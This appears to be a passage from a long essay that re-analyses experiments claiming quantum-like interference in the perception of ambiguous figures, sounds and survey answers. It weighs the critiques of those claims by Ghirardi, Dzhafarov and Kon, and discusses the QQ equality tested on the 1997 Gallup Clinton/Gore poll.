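| Yes to A after yes to B | 12 | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| Yes to A after no to B | 6 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All who say yes to A after B | 18 | 20 | 20 | 16 |

In experiment 1, 24 of 36 people said yes to A alone, and 18 of 36 said yes after B. Together that is 42 yes and 30 no answers among 72 people. If the groups did not differ, we would expect 21 yes and 15 no answers in each. Each of the four counts is off by 3, so

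χ² = 9/21 + 9/21 + 9/15 + 9/15 = 0.43 + 0.43 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 2.06

Chance alone gives a value of 2.06 or more about 15% of the time.

Now suppose that each group had 100 people, with 66.67 yes answers in one and 50 in the other. The expected counts are 58.33 yes and 41.67 no, and each observed count is off by 8.33. Then

χ² = 69.44/58.33 + 69.44/58.33 + 69.44/41.67 + 69.44/41.67 = 5.71

This is the published value. The same procedure gives the published 5.55 for experiment 2. For experiments 3 and 4, it gives the published 3.44 and 6.58 if one first rounds the percentages to whole numbers (50 against 63, and 65 against 47). All four values are very unlikely to match by chance.

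Treating 36 people as 100 multiplies chi-square by 100/36, or almost 2.8. These are the corrected values:

| | Published χ² | χ² with the stated group sizes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 5.71 | 2.06 | 0.15 |
| Experiment 2 | 5.55 | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Experiment 3 | 3.44 | 1.02 | 0.31 |
| Experiment 4 | 6.58 | 2.15 | 0.14 |

None of the four chi-squares is close to 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Four weak results could still be significant when combined, and summing the chi-squares tests this even if the gaps go in different directions. The sum is 6.66, and chance alone would give a sum at least that large about 15% of the time.

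Experiments 2 and 3 also show how much these rates vary when interference can't be involved. Because the experimenters exchanged the pictures, the second group in experiment 2 and the first group in experiment 3 saw the same picture without seeing another figure first. Yet 16 of 26 people (62%) gave the + reading in experiment 2 and 16 of 32 (50%) gave it in experiment 3. This difference of 12 percentage points is about the size of the gap that Conte and colleagues attribute to interference in experiment 3. If + meant the same reading both times, the 62% is also almost the same as the 62.5% who gave that reading in experiment 3 after seeing the other picture. With 62% as the estimate for that picture alone, λ in experiment 3 would be −0.02 instead of −0.25.

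This doesn't prove that B had no effect on A, because the experiments were too small to tell whether the sum rule held. For gaps of the size observed, an experiment would need roughly 120 to 240 people per group to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, and these groups had between 26 and 36.

### A puzzle in the counts

Four counts determine all the other results in each experiment: how many people said yes to A alone, yes to B, yes to A after yes to B, and yes to A after no to B. Across the four experiments, all 16 counts are even. If odd and even counts were equally likely, this would happen by chance about once in 65,000 times.

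The pattern would arise if the groups had half as many people as stated (18, 13, 16 and 17), or if each viewer contributed two identical answers. The 2003 proportions don't show this pattern. For example, they imply that 25 of 27 students said yes to B in the first experiment and that 17 of those 25 then said yes to A.

The second group of experiment 2 in 2009, with 26 people, also has exactly the same three proportions as the second group of the 2008 experiment, with 13. In the 2008 group, eight people chose the + reading of B. Six of those eight then chose the + reading of A, as did four of the other five. Conte and colleagues describe the 2009 work as completely new, so the match may be a coincidence.

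If there were half as many independent answers as the stated group sizes suggest, the four chi-squares would fall to 1.03, 0.72, 0.51 and 1.07, which sum to 3.33. Chance alone would produce a sum at least that large half the time.

### Do the answers fit the quantum rule?

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues point out that Conte's model gives each answer a single axis, so it has to obey reciprocity, and the rates of yes to A after the two answers to B must add up to 1. In the 2009 data the sums are:

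| | After yes to B | After no to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.975 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 1.550 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 1.133 |
| Experiment 4 | 0.167 | 0.636 | 0.803 |

Experiment 1 fits almost perfectly. The deviations in experiments 3 and 4 are small enough to be chance, given how few people there are in each cell. Experiment 2 is harder to reconcile with the rule. If the two rates added up to 1, people who said yes to B would say yes to A as often as people who said no to B say no to A. But 12 of the 16 people who said yes to B said yes to A, while only 2 of the 10 who said no to B said no to A (p = 0.014, exact test). The chance that at least one of four experiments would deviate this much is about 5%. If the true counts are half as large, the p-value for experiment 2 rises to 0.10.

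So these data deviate more clearly from the simplest quantum-like model than from the sum rule. The evidence is weak in both cases, but the first deviation counts against the "mental state wavefunction" that Conte and colleagues published for experiment 2, since its construction requires the two rates to add up to 1.

Experiments 2 and 3 together supply both orders for one pair of pictures, which allows a fuller test. Call the pictures X and Y and assume that + kept its meaning. Reciprocity then requires four rates to be equal:

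- yes to X after yes to Y: 12 of 16 (75%)
- yes to Y after yes to X: 16 of 20 (80%)
- no to X after no to Y: 2 of 10 (20%)
- no to Y after no to X: 8 of 12 (67%)

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues compared such rates in pairs for these two experiments. They considered the samples too small, but in one comparison they rejected the hypothesis that the rates were equal, and they concluded that the model fails.

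### Ghirardi's objection

In *Quantum Mechanics and Perceptive Processes* (2014), the physicist GianCarlo Ghirardi criticises a later paper in which Conte again used ambiguous figures to argue for quantum superpositions in perception. He discusses a passage about people who look at figure B, are sure which reading they see, and then look at figure A. In quantum theory, being sure means the state has already collapsed onto one of B's two axes. A group of such people is a mixture, with some on one axis and some on the other, and the quantum rules then give the ordinary classical sum for A. An interference term would appear only if the viewers were still in a superposition, but then they could not be sure what they had seen in B. Ghirardi concludes that Conte's argument is contradictory.

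He is right about people who have seen and judged B. The two-group design avoids this objection because the interference term describes the first group, who never saw B. For the second group, the projective model and classical probability agree on the sum. It remains doubtful whether anyone in the first group was in a superposition with respect to a picture that nobody had shown them. A model may assign them such a state, but a gap of six people in 36 is weak evidence for it.

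Ghirardi also points out that the page showing Rubin's vase and faces is a single, classical object that doesn't change. A viewer sees one reading at a time, and the reading changes, but this doesn't show that the viewer's conscious state is a quantum superposition. Modellers who use quantum probability only as mathematics can accept this point. Conte and colleagues go further, writing in 2009 that the brain "works directly with mental wave functions", although they also reject any reduction of mental processes to quantum physics.

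### A test with music

Souparno Roy, Ranjan Sengupta, Guhathakurata and Ghosh applied the two-group design to sound in 2016. They asked 32 listeners whether two clips of music had the same tempo, yes or no. Seven of the 16 who got only A said yes to it, compared with 5 of the 16 who got B first. Roy and colleagues concluded that the classical formula fails and that the perception of ambiguous sounds is definitely non-classical.

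The rates are 0.4375 and 0.3125, so the gap is 0.125, or two listeners out of 16. To get λ, one also needs to know how the five people who said yes to A in the second group had answered B. Four of them had given one answer and one had given the other. The summands are therefore 4/16 and 1/16, and

λ = 0.125 / (2 × √(0.25 × 0.0625)) = 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5

That is halfway to the largest value possible in quantum physics, but it would have been zero if two more people in the second group had said yes.

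With numbers this small, the chi-square test is only approximate, and an exact test is better. There are 12 yes answers among 32 people. Suppose that B makes no difference, so that chance alone determines which of the two groups each yes falls into. The most even split is six in each group. The chance of exactly that split is the number of ways to choose 6 people from 16, squared, divided by the number of ways to choose 12 from 32:

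8008² / 225,792,840 = 0.28

Every other split is at least as uneven as the 7 and 5 that Roy and colleagues observed. The probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large (the p-value) is therefore 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

How many listeners would it take to detect such a gap, if it were real? The usual standard is an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. The number needed in each group is approximately

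n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors that a gap must reach to be significant, and 0.84 is the extra margin that makes it reach that point 80% of the time. Putting in the two rates gives

n = 7.85 × (0.246 + 0.215) / 0.0156 ≈ 230

With 16 listeners in each group, a real gap of this size would reach significance only about one time in ten. Detecting it reliably would take about 460 listeners instead of 32. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −21 to +46 percentage points, so the data are compatible with B making people much less likely to say yes, making them somewhat more likely to, or having no effect.

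### Is a tempo comparison ambiguous?

Whether two clips have the same tempo could be checked with a metronome, so a listener's answer can be wrong. Listeners who aren't sure may guess, and their guesses may differ. By contrast, neither reading of a Necker cube is the correct one, so seeing the cube from below is not an error.

Some music has an ambiguous tempo because a listener can follow every beat or every second beat, which makes it feel half as fast. *Auditory scene analysis* argues that composers have long used ambiguity in what people hear. But answers to "Do these have the same tempo?" don't show which beat the listener was following, so they can't separate this kind of ambiguity from plain difficulty. The 2003 question about whether figures were equal has the same problem.

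The sum rule still applies when listeners make a hard comparison, but there is less reason to expect a superposition. An ambiguous figure has two complete readings to superpose, whereas a hard comparison may involve only a noisy estimate that falls on one side or the other of a listener's threshold for "the same".

The "Laurel/Yanny" clip is a better candidate. This recording of a dictionary pronunciation went viral because some people heard "Laurel" and others "Yanny". In a student thesis, *An Exploration of Bistable Auditory Experiences*, Rabinowitz played it to 46 students at Ramapo College in New Jersey. Each student then heard the word they had not reported, repeated, before hearing the clip again. Next came a tone meant to favour the word they had not just reported, and then the clip a third time. Ten students switched at some point, nine of them after the repeated word. Of the others,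 24 heard only "Laurel" and 12 heard only "Yanny". No control group heard the clip three times with nothing in between, and Rabinowitz notes that the ten might have switched anyway.

The 36 students who never switched illustrate a problem with every two-group experiment. If half of a group says yes, each person might have been equally ready to say yes or no, as in a superposition at 45 degrees, or half might have been certain to say yes and the other half certain to say no. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same person repeatedly would help, but the earlier answers would become part of the context of the later ones.

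Rabinowitz also describes a much larger experiment by Bosker in 2018, with 532 participants. They heard seven versions of the clip, ranging from the most "Laurel"-like to the most "Yanny"-like. Before each one, they heard a telephone number with mainly high or mainly low frequencies. More of them reported "Yanny" after the low-frequency number. An earlier sound can therefore change what people hear, and a sample of this size is large enough to show it. Bosker's experiment did not test the sum rule, but this kind of effect would produce a nonzero λ in such a test.

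### Later experiments with figures

There seems to be no published replication of the four 2009 experiments with the same figures. Later work has mostly turned to inequalities, which also combine results from several groups. Conte, Khrennikov and their colleagues had already tested one in 2008, based on Bell's inequality, a limit in physics that quantum systems can exceed but certain classical ones can't. For three ambiguous figures a, b and c, they derived the limit that the rate of yes to a after yes to b, plus the rate of yes to c after no to b, must be at least the rate of yes to a after yes to c. With 144 people, the first two rates were 0.59 and 0.66 and the third was 0.53, so the data were well within the limit.

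*Violation of contextual generalization of the Leggett-Garg inequality* (2014) reports a violation of a different inequality in a test with Schröder's stair, a drawing of a staircase in which either of two surfaces can look like the front. Which surface seems to be in front depends partly on the tilt of the drawing. The experimenters showed it at various tilts to three groups of 55, 48 and 48 people, and the first group saw the tilts in random order.

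Zhan, Khrennikov and Zhu (2024), in *Violation of Leggett–Garg Inequality in Perceiving Cup-like Objects and Cognitive Contextuality*, did something similar with 176 drawings of a container that differ only in width. Participants said whether each one was a cup. Three groups of 31 people saw the drawings in different orders, one from narrowest to widest, one from widest to narrowest, and one in an irregular order. For many of the drawings, the share of people who said "cup" differed significantly between the groups. The ambiguity here is in the word "cup" rather than in the drawings.

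The inequality itself is simple. Pick three of the drawings. For any two of them, let C be the share of people who give both the same answer minus the share who give them different answers. Then calculate

K = C(first, second) + C(second, third) − C(first, third)

If one person answers all three, K for that person is 1 or −3. When the first two answers agree and the last two agree, the first and third also agree, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If exactly one of those pairs disagrees, the first and third disagree, and K is again 1. If both disagree, the first and third agree and K is −3. So the average K over any group of people who answered all three can't be more than 1.

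Zhan and colleagues calculated K for every possible trio of drawings. When all three values of C came from the same group, none of the 2,679,600 results was above 1, as the arithmetic requires. When the three values came from three different groups, 36% were above 1. The sum rule also holds within one group but can fail across groups. In a second experiment, 90 people imagined the container with coffee, food or flowers in it, and this also changed which drawings they called cups.

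These order effects are much better established than the gaps in the Bari experiments, although the groups were about the same size. A long series of drawings probably has a larger effect on a person's judgement than a single figure, and 176 answers per person provide more information than one. Zhan and colleagues write that the violation "only means" that no single joint distribution of answers, independent of context, can account for the results of all three groups.

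## Does a gap between two groups break classical probability?

The gaps in the perception experiments are small enough to be chance, but suppose they had been large and certain. Say that 10,000 people see only figure A and 70% of them say yes to it, while another 10,000 see figure B first and 55% of them then say yes to A. By the reasoning of Conte and colleagues, this would violate classical probability. The argument goes:

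- Among the people who saw B first, the share who say yes to A equals the classical sum over their answers to B.
- Chance decided who went into which group, so the groups were alike before anyone saw a figure.
- Saying yes to A is the same event in both groups, so classical probability gives it the same probability in both.
- The two shares differ by far more than chance would produce.
- Therefore classical probability fails for these people.

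The first premise is a matter of counting, and the random assignment and the gap are facts about the experiment. The only premise left to doubt is that a yes to A is the same event in both groups. Kolmogorov's axioms don't include this premise. They require each event to have one probability, but they don't determine which occurrences in the world count as the same event.

A drug trial has the same form. Suppose 70% of the patients who get no drug recover, against 55% of those who take it. If we split the treated patients by whether the drug gave them a headache, the sum rule would still give 55% for the treated group as a whole. Doctors would conclude that the drug does harm, not that the difference between the groups violates the law of total probability.

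A chi-square test relies on classical probability. A large chi-square value leads the researcher to conclude that the two groups have different probabilities, which the theory allows. Rejecting classical probability too would mean discarding the calculation that showed the gap was significant.

### Answers in different contexts are different variables

Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Maria Kon of Purdue University developed a general version of this objection. They begin with random variables, which are quantities whose values depend on chance, such as one person's yes or no to a question. In Kolmogorov's theory, a random variable is a function on some set, here the set of people who might be asked. Two random variables have a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of their values, only if they are functions on the same set.

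Everyone in the group that saw B first answered both questions, so we can count how many people gave each pair of answers, and the answers to B and A have a joint distribution. But nobody answered A both alone and after B, so there are no pairs of those answers to count. Dzhafarov and Kon call such variables "stochastically unrelated", which is different from independent. Two dice thrown together are independent, but we can still count how often both show a six.

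They therefore label every answer with both its question and its context. The experiment then has three variables: "A alone", "B before A" and "A after B". The sum rule connects the last two, but nothing in classical probability equates "A alone" with "A after B". Dzhafarov and Kon even hold that calling them equal is meaningless, because equality is a claim about how often two variables coincide. They add that a variable's distribution is part of its identity, so an answer that is yes 70% of the time can't be the same variable as one that is yes 55% of the time.

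Dzhafarov and Kon compare question order with tone of voice. An experimenter could ask half the participants a question in a friendly tone and the other half in a hostile one, or ask half "Is it 11 am now?" and the other half "Is 11 am the correct time at this moment?" If the rates of yes differed, we would conclude that tone or wording matters. They see changing what comes before the question as logically no different.

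The same labelling lets classical probability represent order, despite the common complaint that it can't because "A and B" is the same event as "B and A". "Yes to A at time 1 and yes to B at time 2" is the same event as "yes to B at time 2 and yes to A at time 1", but "yes to B at time 1 and yes to A at time 2" is a different event and can have a different probability.

As an example of the error, Dzhafarov and Kon quote Khrennikov, who wrote in a 2010 book that the formula of total probability "is violated in some experiments on recognition of ambiguous pictures". They also point out that the sum rule follows from additivity and elementary set theory. Anyone who thinks an experiment has violated the sum rule must think it has violated those too.

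Dzhafarov and Kon accept that this makes classical probability impossible to refute, since a new label can account for any discrepancy. They regard the theory as a universal language, like logic or set theory, that makes no predictions about the world. We can use it to calculate the chance of an even number from the chances of the six faces of a die, but not to find out whether the die is fair. For that we need a theory of dice, and for the effect of figure B on figure A we need a theory of perception. This seems right for both mechanical and mental cases, but it also means that fitting the data under contextual labels is no achievement for the classical side.

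### Ballentine, Feynman and an urn

The argument is older than quantum-like models of judgement, because physicists had the same dispute about electrons. In 1951 Richard Feynman concluded from the two-slit experiment that nature doesn't combine probabilities by the classical laws. In 1986 the physicist Leslie Ballentine replied that Feynman's argument "draws its radical conclusion from an incorrect application of probability theory", in words that *Relational causality and classical probability* (2014) reprints. Ballentine wrote the three arrival rates as conditional probabilities, one for each arrangement of the slits. Let X be an arrival at some spot, C₁ and C₂ the arrangements with only one slit open, and C₃ the arrangement with both open. The experiment shows that

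P(X|C₃) ≠ P(X|C₁) + P(X|C₂)

The sum rule for exclusive events applies under a single condition, and here there are three, so the inequality doesn't violate the rule. According to *Toward a More Natural Expression of Quantum Logic with Boolean Fractions*, Ballentine was restating an objection that the mathematician Bernard Koopman had raised in the 1950s. Feynman's position is less clear than his critics suggest. Dzhafarov and Kon note that he wrote, on the same page of the 1951 paper, that "the concept of probability is not altered in quantum mechanics", and that only the method of calculating probabilities changes.

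An urn can produce the same "violation". Porta Mana (2020), in *The rule of conditional probability is valid in quantum theory*, puts one blue and one red ball in an urn and draws twice. Under one procedure, he puts a blue ball back after the first draw but throws a red one away. If the first ball is blue, the second is blue half the time. If the first is red, the second is certain to be blue. The chance that the second ball is blue is therefore

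0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

Under the opposite procedure, he puts red back and throws blue away, and the chance is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The sum rule holds under each procedure but fails by 0.5 if the left-hand side comes from one procedure and the right-hand side from the other. With 0.25 as the rate for "A alone" and 0.25 and 0.5 as the two summands, λ is −0.71, which corresponds to a phase of 135 degrees, even though the urn involves no interference.

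Porta Mana also shows that a gap of zero proves little. In his example, the second ball is blue half the time whether he puts every ball back or none, although the second draw depends completely on the first when he puts none back. The two totals agree because of the particular numbers he uses.

Ballentine's conditional probabilities suit the two-group design especially well, because chance really does decide which condition each person gets. We can put everyone into one table if we allow a third entry for B, "not asked". With the invented figures, for every 200 people:

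| | Yes to A | No to A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked B | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Yes to B | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| No to B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 125 | 75 | 200 |

The sum rule now has three terms:

p(A) = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.35 + 0.225 + 0.05 = 0.625

This is 125 out of 200, as it has to be. Dzhafarov and Kon prefer to treat contexts as labels rather than conditions because the choice of context need not be random. A physicist could leave both slits open for a year and then close one for a year, and being in either year would have no defined probability.

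### Khrennikov's reply

Khrennikov accepts much of this in *Classical versus quantum probability* (2018). He agrees that people have often been vague when saying that classical probability does not apply, and he had himself long attached every probability to a context. In *Quantum-like model of unconscious–conscious dynamics* (2015), he had claimed only that data on ambiguous figures resist "straightforward" embedding in Kolmogorov's framework. But he still thinks quantum probability is the better tool.

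One of his reasons is that quantum mechanics deals only with what experimenters can observe. He holds that a single Kolmogorov probability space can cover all the arrangements of the slits only if it includes unobservable events, such as an electron passing through the left slit while both are open. For the ambiguous figures, the corresponding event would be the answer that someone who never saw B would have given to it.

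Dzhafarov and Kon reply that a basic description doesn't need such events. We can observe whether the particle hit the detector and which slits were open. Those two facts define four variables, one for each arrangement of the slits. The claim that the single-slit rates add up to the rate for both slits is an extra assumption from physics, and experiments have shown it to be false. They are clearly right that a basic description of the two-group design doesn't need such events, because the table of 200 people contains only groups and key presses.

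Khrennikov's other reason is that there seems to be no "right coupling" of the contexts, whereas quantum theory has a single state and a single representation of each question. A coupling is an imagined joint distribution for variables that don't have one. Here it would specify how the same 100 people would have answered A in both conditions. Seventy would say yes to A alone and 55 would say yes after B, but the data don't determine how many would say yes both times. It could be any number from 25 to 55, so anywhere from 15 to 75 people would change their answer. Even if we assume as little change as possible, 15 people would switch from yes to no, and the data don't determine who they are. They could all have said yes to B, or all have said no.

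Dzhafarov and Kon answer that a coupling is a counterfactual, a way in which unrelated variables could have been related. A system has many couplings, just as a whole number has many factors, and no single one is the true one. Quantum theory gives a unique answer by adding assumptions about the system, and the predictions that follow from them can be wrong.

I think this is the more interesting half of the exchange, because the uniqueness Khrennikov values matters only if the extra assumptions are true. A theory of perception that specified which 15 people would switch would also be unique, even if it were wrong.

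### What Busemeyer and Ghirardi add

In April 2018 Jerome Busemeyer told Dzhafarov and Kon that by "violation" he and his colleagues mean that the probability of an event can depend on what else the experimenter records with it, not that the sum rule fails as a formula. Dzhafarov and Kon welcomed this and noted that it leaves the classical law intact. The remaining disagreement with Busemeyer is about quality of explanation, since he and his colleagues accept that classical models of order effects exist but regard them as contrived.

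The quantum-like model also violates the assumption that its critics reject, because it gives A one probability for people who answer it first and another for people who have just answered B.

Ghirardi's objection to Conte leads to the same point. Viewers who are sure of their reading of B obey the classical sum, so in the two-group design the interference term applies to the people who never saw B. If seeing B left the superposition undisturbed, both groups would be in the same state when they met A and would say yes to it equally often. The model produces a gap only because answering B changes people's state. In *Additional Comments Added to Our Recent Answer to G. Ghirardi*, Conte describes this collapse of the superposition as a purely informational process in which consciousness selects among alternatives.

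### Ordinary reasons for a gap

If B changes people, it could do so in several ways familiar to psychologists. Priming makes a particular response to the next stimulus more likely. Carry-over is the tendency to repeat one's last answer. Adaptation favours the reading that the viewer has not just seen. Practice makes people quicker and surer at a task. Conte and colleagues knew of the risk, and wrote that "recent or repeated prior use of a representation" may favour that representation. Yet in their design one group had interpreted an ambiguous picture and pressed a key less than a second before seeing A, while the other group did the task for the first time with A. They had no third group that saw an unambiguous picture before A, which would have helped to separate these effects.

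Context can greatly change what people see. In *Disambiguating vision with sound* (2024), Gori, Burr and Campus had 16 people look at a version of Rubin's vase and report continuously whether they saw the vase or the faces. Participants saw faces 51% of the time in silence and 78% while listening to two people talking, and all 16 showed the effect. A barking dog, saxophone music and trying to see the faces made no significant difference. When the experimenters blurred the picture, participants listening to conversation saw faces 84% of the time, which fits the standard view that the brain combines the senses according to how reliable each is.

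The shift of 27 percentage points is larger than any gap in the Bari experiments, and Gori and colleagues explain it without changing probability theory. But it doesn't show that one figure has a lasting effect on the next, because the sound played while people looked, and the effect disappeared as soon as barking replaced the conversation.

Experiments with two stimuli in a row are closer to the two-group design. In *An efficient Bayesian observer model of attractive and repulsive temporal context effects*, Van Geert, Ivančir and Wagemans (2024) model earlier experiments in which viewers saw a lattice of dots for 800 milliseconds and then a more ambiguous one for 300. Viewers can group the dots into lines in several directions. They tended to see the same direction in the second lattice as they had seen in the first. But the more strongly the spacing of the first lattice favoured a direction,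 the less likely they were to see that direction in the second. Almost every participant showed both effects, and a Bayesian model, which combines expectations with sensory evidence by the rules of classical probability, reproduced them.

Such effects can raise or lower the rate of yes to A, and the Bari gaps also went in both directions. They need not produce a gap. Suppose half of the viewers say yes to A when they see it alone, 70% do so after yes to B, and 30% do so after no to B. If B divides people evenly, the total after B is still 50%, although B shifts the rate by 20 percentage points in each group. If 80% say yes to B, the total is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The gap therefore depends on how B divides people as well as on how strongly it influences them.

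The evidence for particular mechanisms is more mixed. In *Cross-modal auditory priors drive the perception of bistable visual stimuli*, people repeated their answer from the previous ambiguous trial more often than chance, and they had no significant overall preference for one answer that could explain this. *Priming and reversals of the perceived ambiguous orientation of a structure-from-motion shape* describes viewers who see a cylinder with a clear orientation and then report the same orientation in an ambiguous one. In *Top-down resolution of visual ambiguity*, an unambiguous lattice of cubes instead made viewers more likely to report the other interpretation, but only in one of the two conditions.

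Timing also matters. *Reconstructing a disambiguation sequence that forms perceptual memory of multistable displays* (Pastukhov, Koßmann and Carbon, 2023) summarises what people see when an ambiguous display disappears and comes back. After a blank of less than about half a second, they tend to see the same reading again, and after half a second to a second, they tend to see the opposite one. After longer blanks, a weak perceptual memory takes over. The 800 milliseconds in the Bari experiments would fall in the range that favours the opposite reading. But these findings concern the same display shown repeatedly, and the memory disappears if the display changes much, so they may not apply to a swan followed by a rabbit.

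Hearing shows similar effects, which bears on the experiment with music clips. *Spatially dynamic binaural cues have a larger influence on auditory stream segregation* reports that listeners keep hearing a sequence of tones the same way as the sounds change, most strongly where the sequence is most ambiguous. As for practice, Maksimenko, Kuc and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of repetition on the behavioral and neuronal responses*, found that people judged a highly ambiguous Necker cube faster and more accurately when the previous cube was also highly ambiguous.

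None of these studies used the Bari figures, so they can't show which mechanism, if any, was at work there. But they make it unreasonable to assume that responses to a figure have the same probabilities whatever came before it. Dzhafarov and Kon think such influence is inherent in human behaviour, while Khrennikov leaves open whether better experiments might remove it.

### Predictions that could fail

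A gap doesn't favour the ordinary explanations over the quantum-like one either. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* proves that a classical model in which answering changes the person's state can fit any data from questions asked in sequence. Because the model is this flexible, a good fit supports it no more than it supports λ. There is a similar dispute about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players decides whether to cooperate with the other. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* traces the apparent violation of classical probability there to a modelling choice.

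Quantum-like models can do better than this when they make specific assumptions. In the simplest projective model, people who give the same answer to B are in the same state afterwards, however they arrived at it. The dot lattice results count against this assumption, because among viewers who saw the same direction in the first lattice, the chance of seeing it again in the second depended on how strongly the first lattice had favoured it. A modeller could treat each spacing of the dots as a separate question with its own axes, but would then have to find those axes without using the answers they are meant to predict.

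The QQ equality, which has no adjustable parameters, is a better prospect. Dzhafarov and Kon agree that classical probability theory can't predict it, but they expect that of an abstract theory. They consider the work on the equality a significant achievement of the quantum approach in psychology. They object to the claim that classical probability has failed, but the equality itself can still be tested by asking two groups the same two questions in opposite orders.

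## Question order in opinion surveys and the QQ equality

Pollsters already had the data for testing the QQ equality. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked half of 1,002 Americans "Do you generally think Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy?" and then the same question about Al Gore, Clinton's vice president. The other half heard the question about Gore first. Clinton got 50% yes when his question came first and 57% when it came second. Gore got 68% when his came first and 60% when it came second. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when each man's question came first and 3 points when it came second.

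Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the joint answers of the 879 people who said either yes or no to both questions. As numbers of people, they are:

| | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 219 (49.0%) | 243 (56.3%) |
| Yes to Clinton only | 20 (4.5%) | 11 (2.5%) |
| Yes to Gore only | 79 (17.7%) | 86 (19.9%) |
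| No to both | 129 (28.9%) | 92 (21.3%) |

This order effect is much better supported than the gaps in the Bari experiments. Chi-square tests give p = 0.02 for the whole table and p = 0.002 for Gore's rate alone. Clinton's rise could still be due to chance (p = 0.11).

When the question about Gore came first, more people said yes to both and fewer said no to both. But the share who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same, at 99 of 447 (22.1%) in one order and 97 of 432 (22.5%) in the other. The QQ equality requires these two shares to be equal.

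### Four types of order effect

In 2002, David Moore reviewed this poll and three others and sorted order effects into four types. He compared how often people say yes to a question when it comes first and when it comes second. The percentages below leave out people who said neither yes nor no, so Clinton's starting figure is 53% instead of 50%.

| Type | Question | Yes when first | Yes when second |
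|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Is Clinton honest? | 53% | 59% |
| | Is Gore honest? | 76% | 67% |
| Contrast | Is Newt Gingrich honest? | 48% | 41% |
| | Is Bob Dole honest? | 69% | 71% |
| Additive | Do many white people dislike black people? | 42% | 54% |
| | Do many black people dislike white people? | 46% | 56% |
| Subtractive | Should Pete Rose be eligible for the Hall of Fame? | 66% | 54% |
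| | Should Joe Jackson be eligible? | 48% | 36% |

The two rates move towards each other in a consistency effect and apart in a contrast effect. Both rise in an additive effect, and both fall in a subtractive effect. Gingrich and Dole led the Republicans in Congress in 1995, and Rose and Jackson were players whom baseball had excluded from its Hall of Fame over gambling.

Survey researchers have ordinary explanations for such effects. People who have granted something to one side may grant it to the other out of a norm of evenhandedness. They may also judge the second thing by contrast with the first, or leave out of a later answer whatever an earlier one already covered. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020) covers 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries, and reports that two classic effects of these kinds occurred in countries that met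 the necessary conditions. These explanations can account for the direction of a shift, but they don't imply that the share of people who answer the two questions differently should be the same in both orders.

### Why the projective model implies the equality

In the plane, the equality follows from reciprocity. The probability that the second answer differs from the first is the squared sine of the angle between the two pairs of axes, regardless of which question came first or how it was answered. In the earlier example, "yes to B" is at 30 degrees and "yes to A" is at 60, so this probability is the squared sine of 30 degrees, or 0.25.

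The equality holds in any number of dimensions, because the chance that someone answers the two questions differently is the squared distance between two points that don't depend on the order of the questions.

- Let s be the person's arrow, a its projection onto "yes to A", and b its projection onto "yes to B". We leave the projections unstretched, so that their squared lengths are probabilities.
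- Suppose A comes first. After a yes, project a onto "no to B" and call the result u. The squared length of u is the chance of "yes to A, then no to B".
- A no to A leaves s − a. Project this onto "yes to B" and call the result v. Its squared length is the chance of "no to A, then yes to B".
- Call w the projection of a onto "yes to B". Then a = u + w. Also b = v + w, because s is the sum of a and s − a, and so their projections onto "yes to B" add up to b.
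- Subtracting gives a − b = u − v. Since u lies in "no to B" and v in "yes to B", they are at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of a − b is the squared length of u plus that of v, which is the chance of two different answers.

If B comes first, the same steps give the squared length of b − a, which is the same number. In the example, a is the point (0.25, 0.43) and b is (0.75, 0.43). They are 0.5 apart, so the squared length is 0.25.

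Wang and Busemeyer reach the equality by another route, which shows what happens to the adjustable part of the model. They write each order effect as

rate when second − rate when first = 2 × (share who say yes to both) − 2θ√(p(A) p(B))

where p(A) and p(B) are the rates when each question comes first, and the share who say yes to both comes from the order in which the question is second. The quantity θ measures how similar the projections onto the two yes answers are. It has the same value in both orders, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it, and what remains is the QQ equality.

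The extra dimensions are necessary because a plane cannot fit the Clinton and Gore poll. When Clinton's question came first, it split people 53.5% to 46.5%. In a plane, Gore's rate after it would have to lie between those two figures, but it was 66.7%. Wang and Busemeyer illustrate their model in a plane with the axes 45 degrees apart. In that example, Clinton's rate is 0.70 and Gore's is 0.96 when each comes first, and both are 0.50 when second. This removes the gap between the two men, but it lowers Clinton's rate when he comes second, whereas in the poll his rate rose.

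### A prediction with nothing to adjust

Researchers calculate both θ and λ from the data they want to explain. The Clinton and Gore poll gives a θ of 0.84, and no value in the usual range would have counted against the model. But the model requires both question orders to give the same θ, and their separate estimates are 0.8397 and 0.8421.

The equality is a single equation relating the observed shares, and the modellers fixed it before looking at the data. In the poll, the share who said yes to both questions rose by 7 points and the share who said no to both fell by nearly 8. If the share who answered the two questions differently had changed by as much, the projective model would have fitted poorly, and no choice of angle or phase could have corrected that. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) still gives this as the reason the result is striking.

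A prediction without free parameters can fail, but passing the test favours the quantum-like model only to the extent that rival models make that result less likely. If some ordinary process also keeps the two shares equal, the test can't distinguish that process from the quantum-like model.

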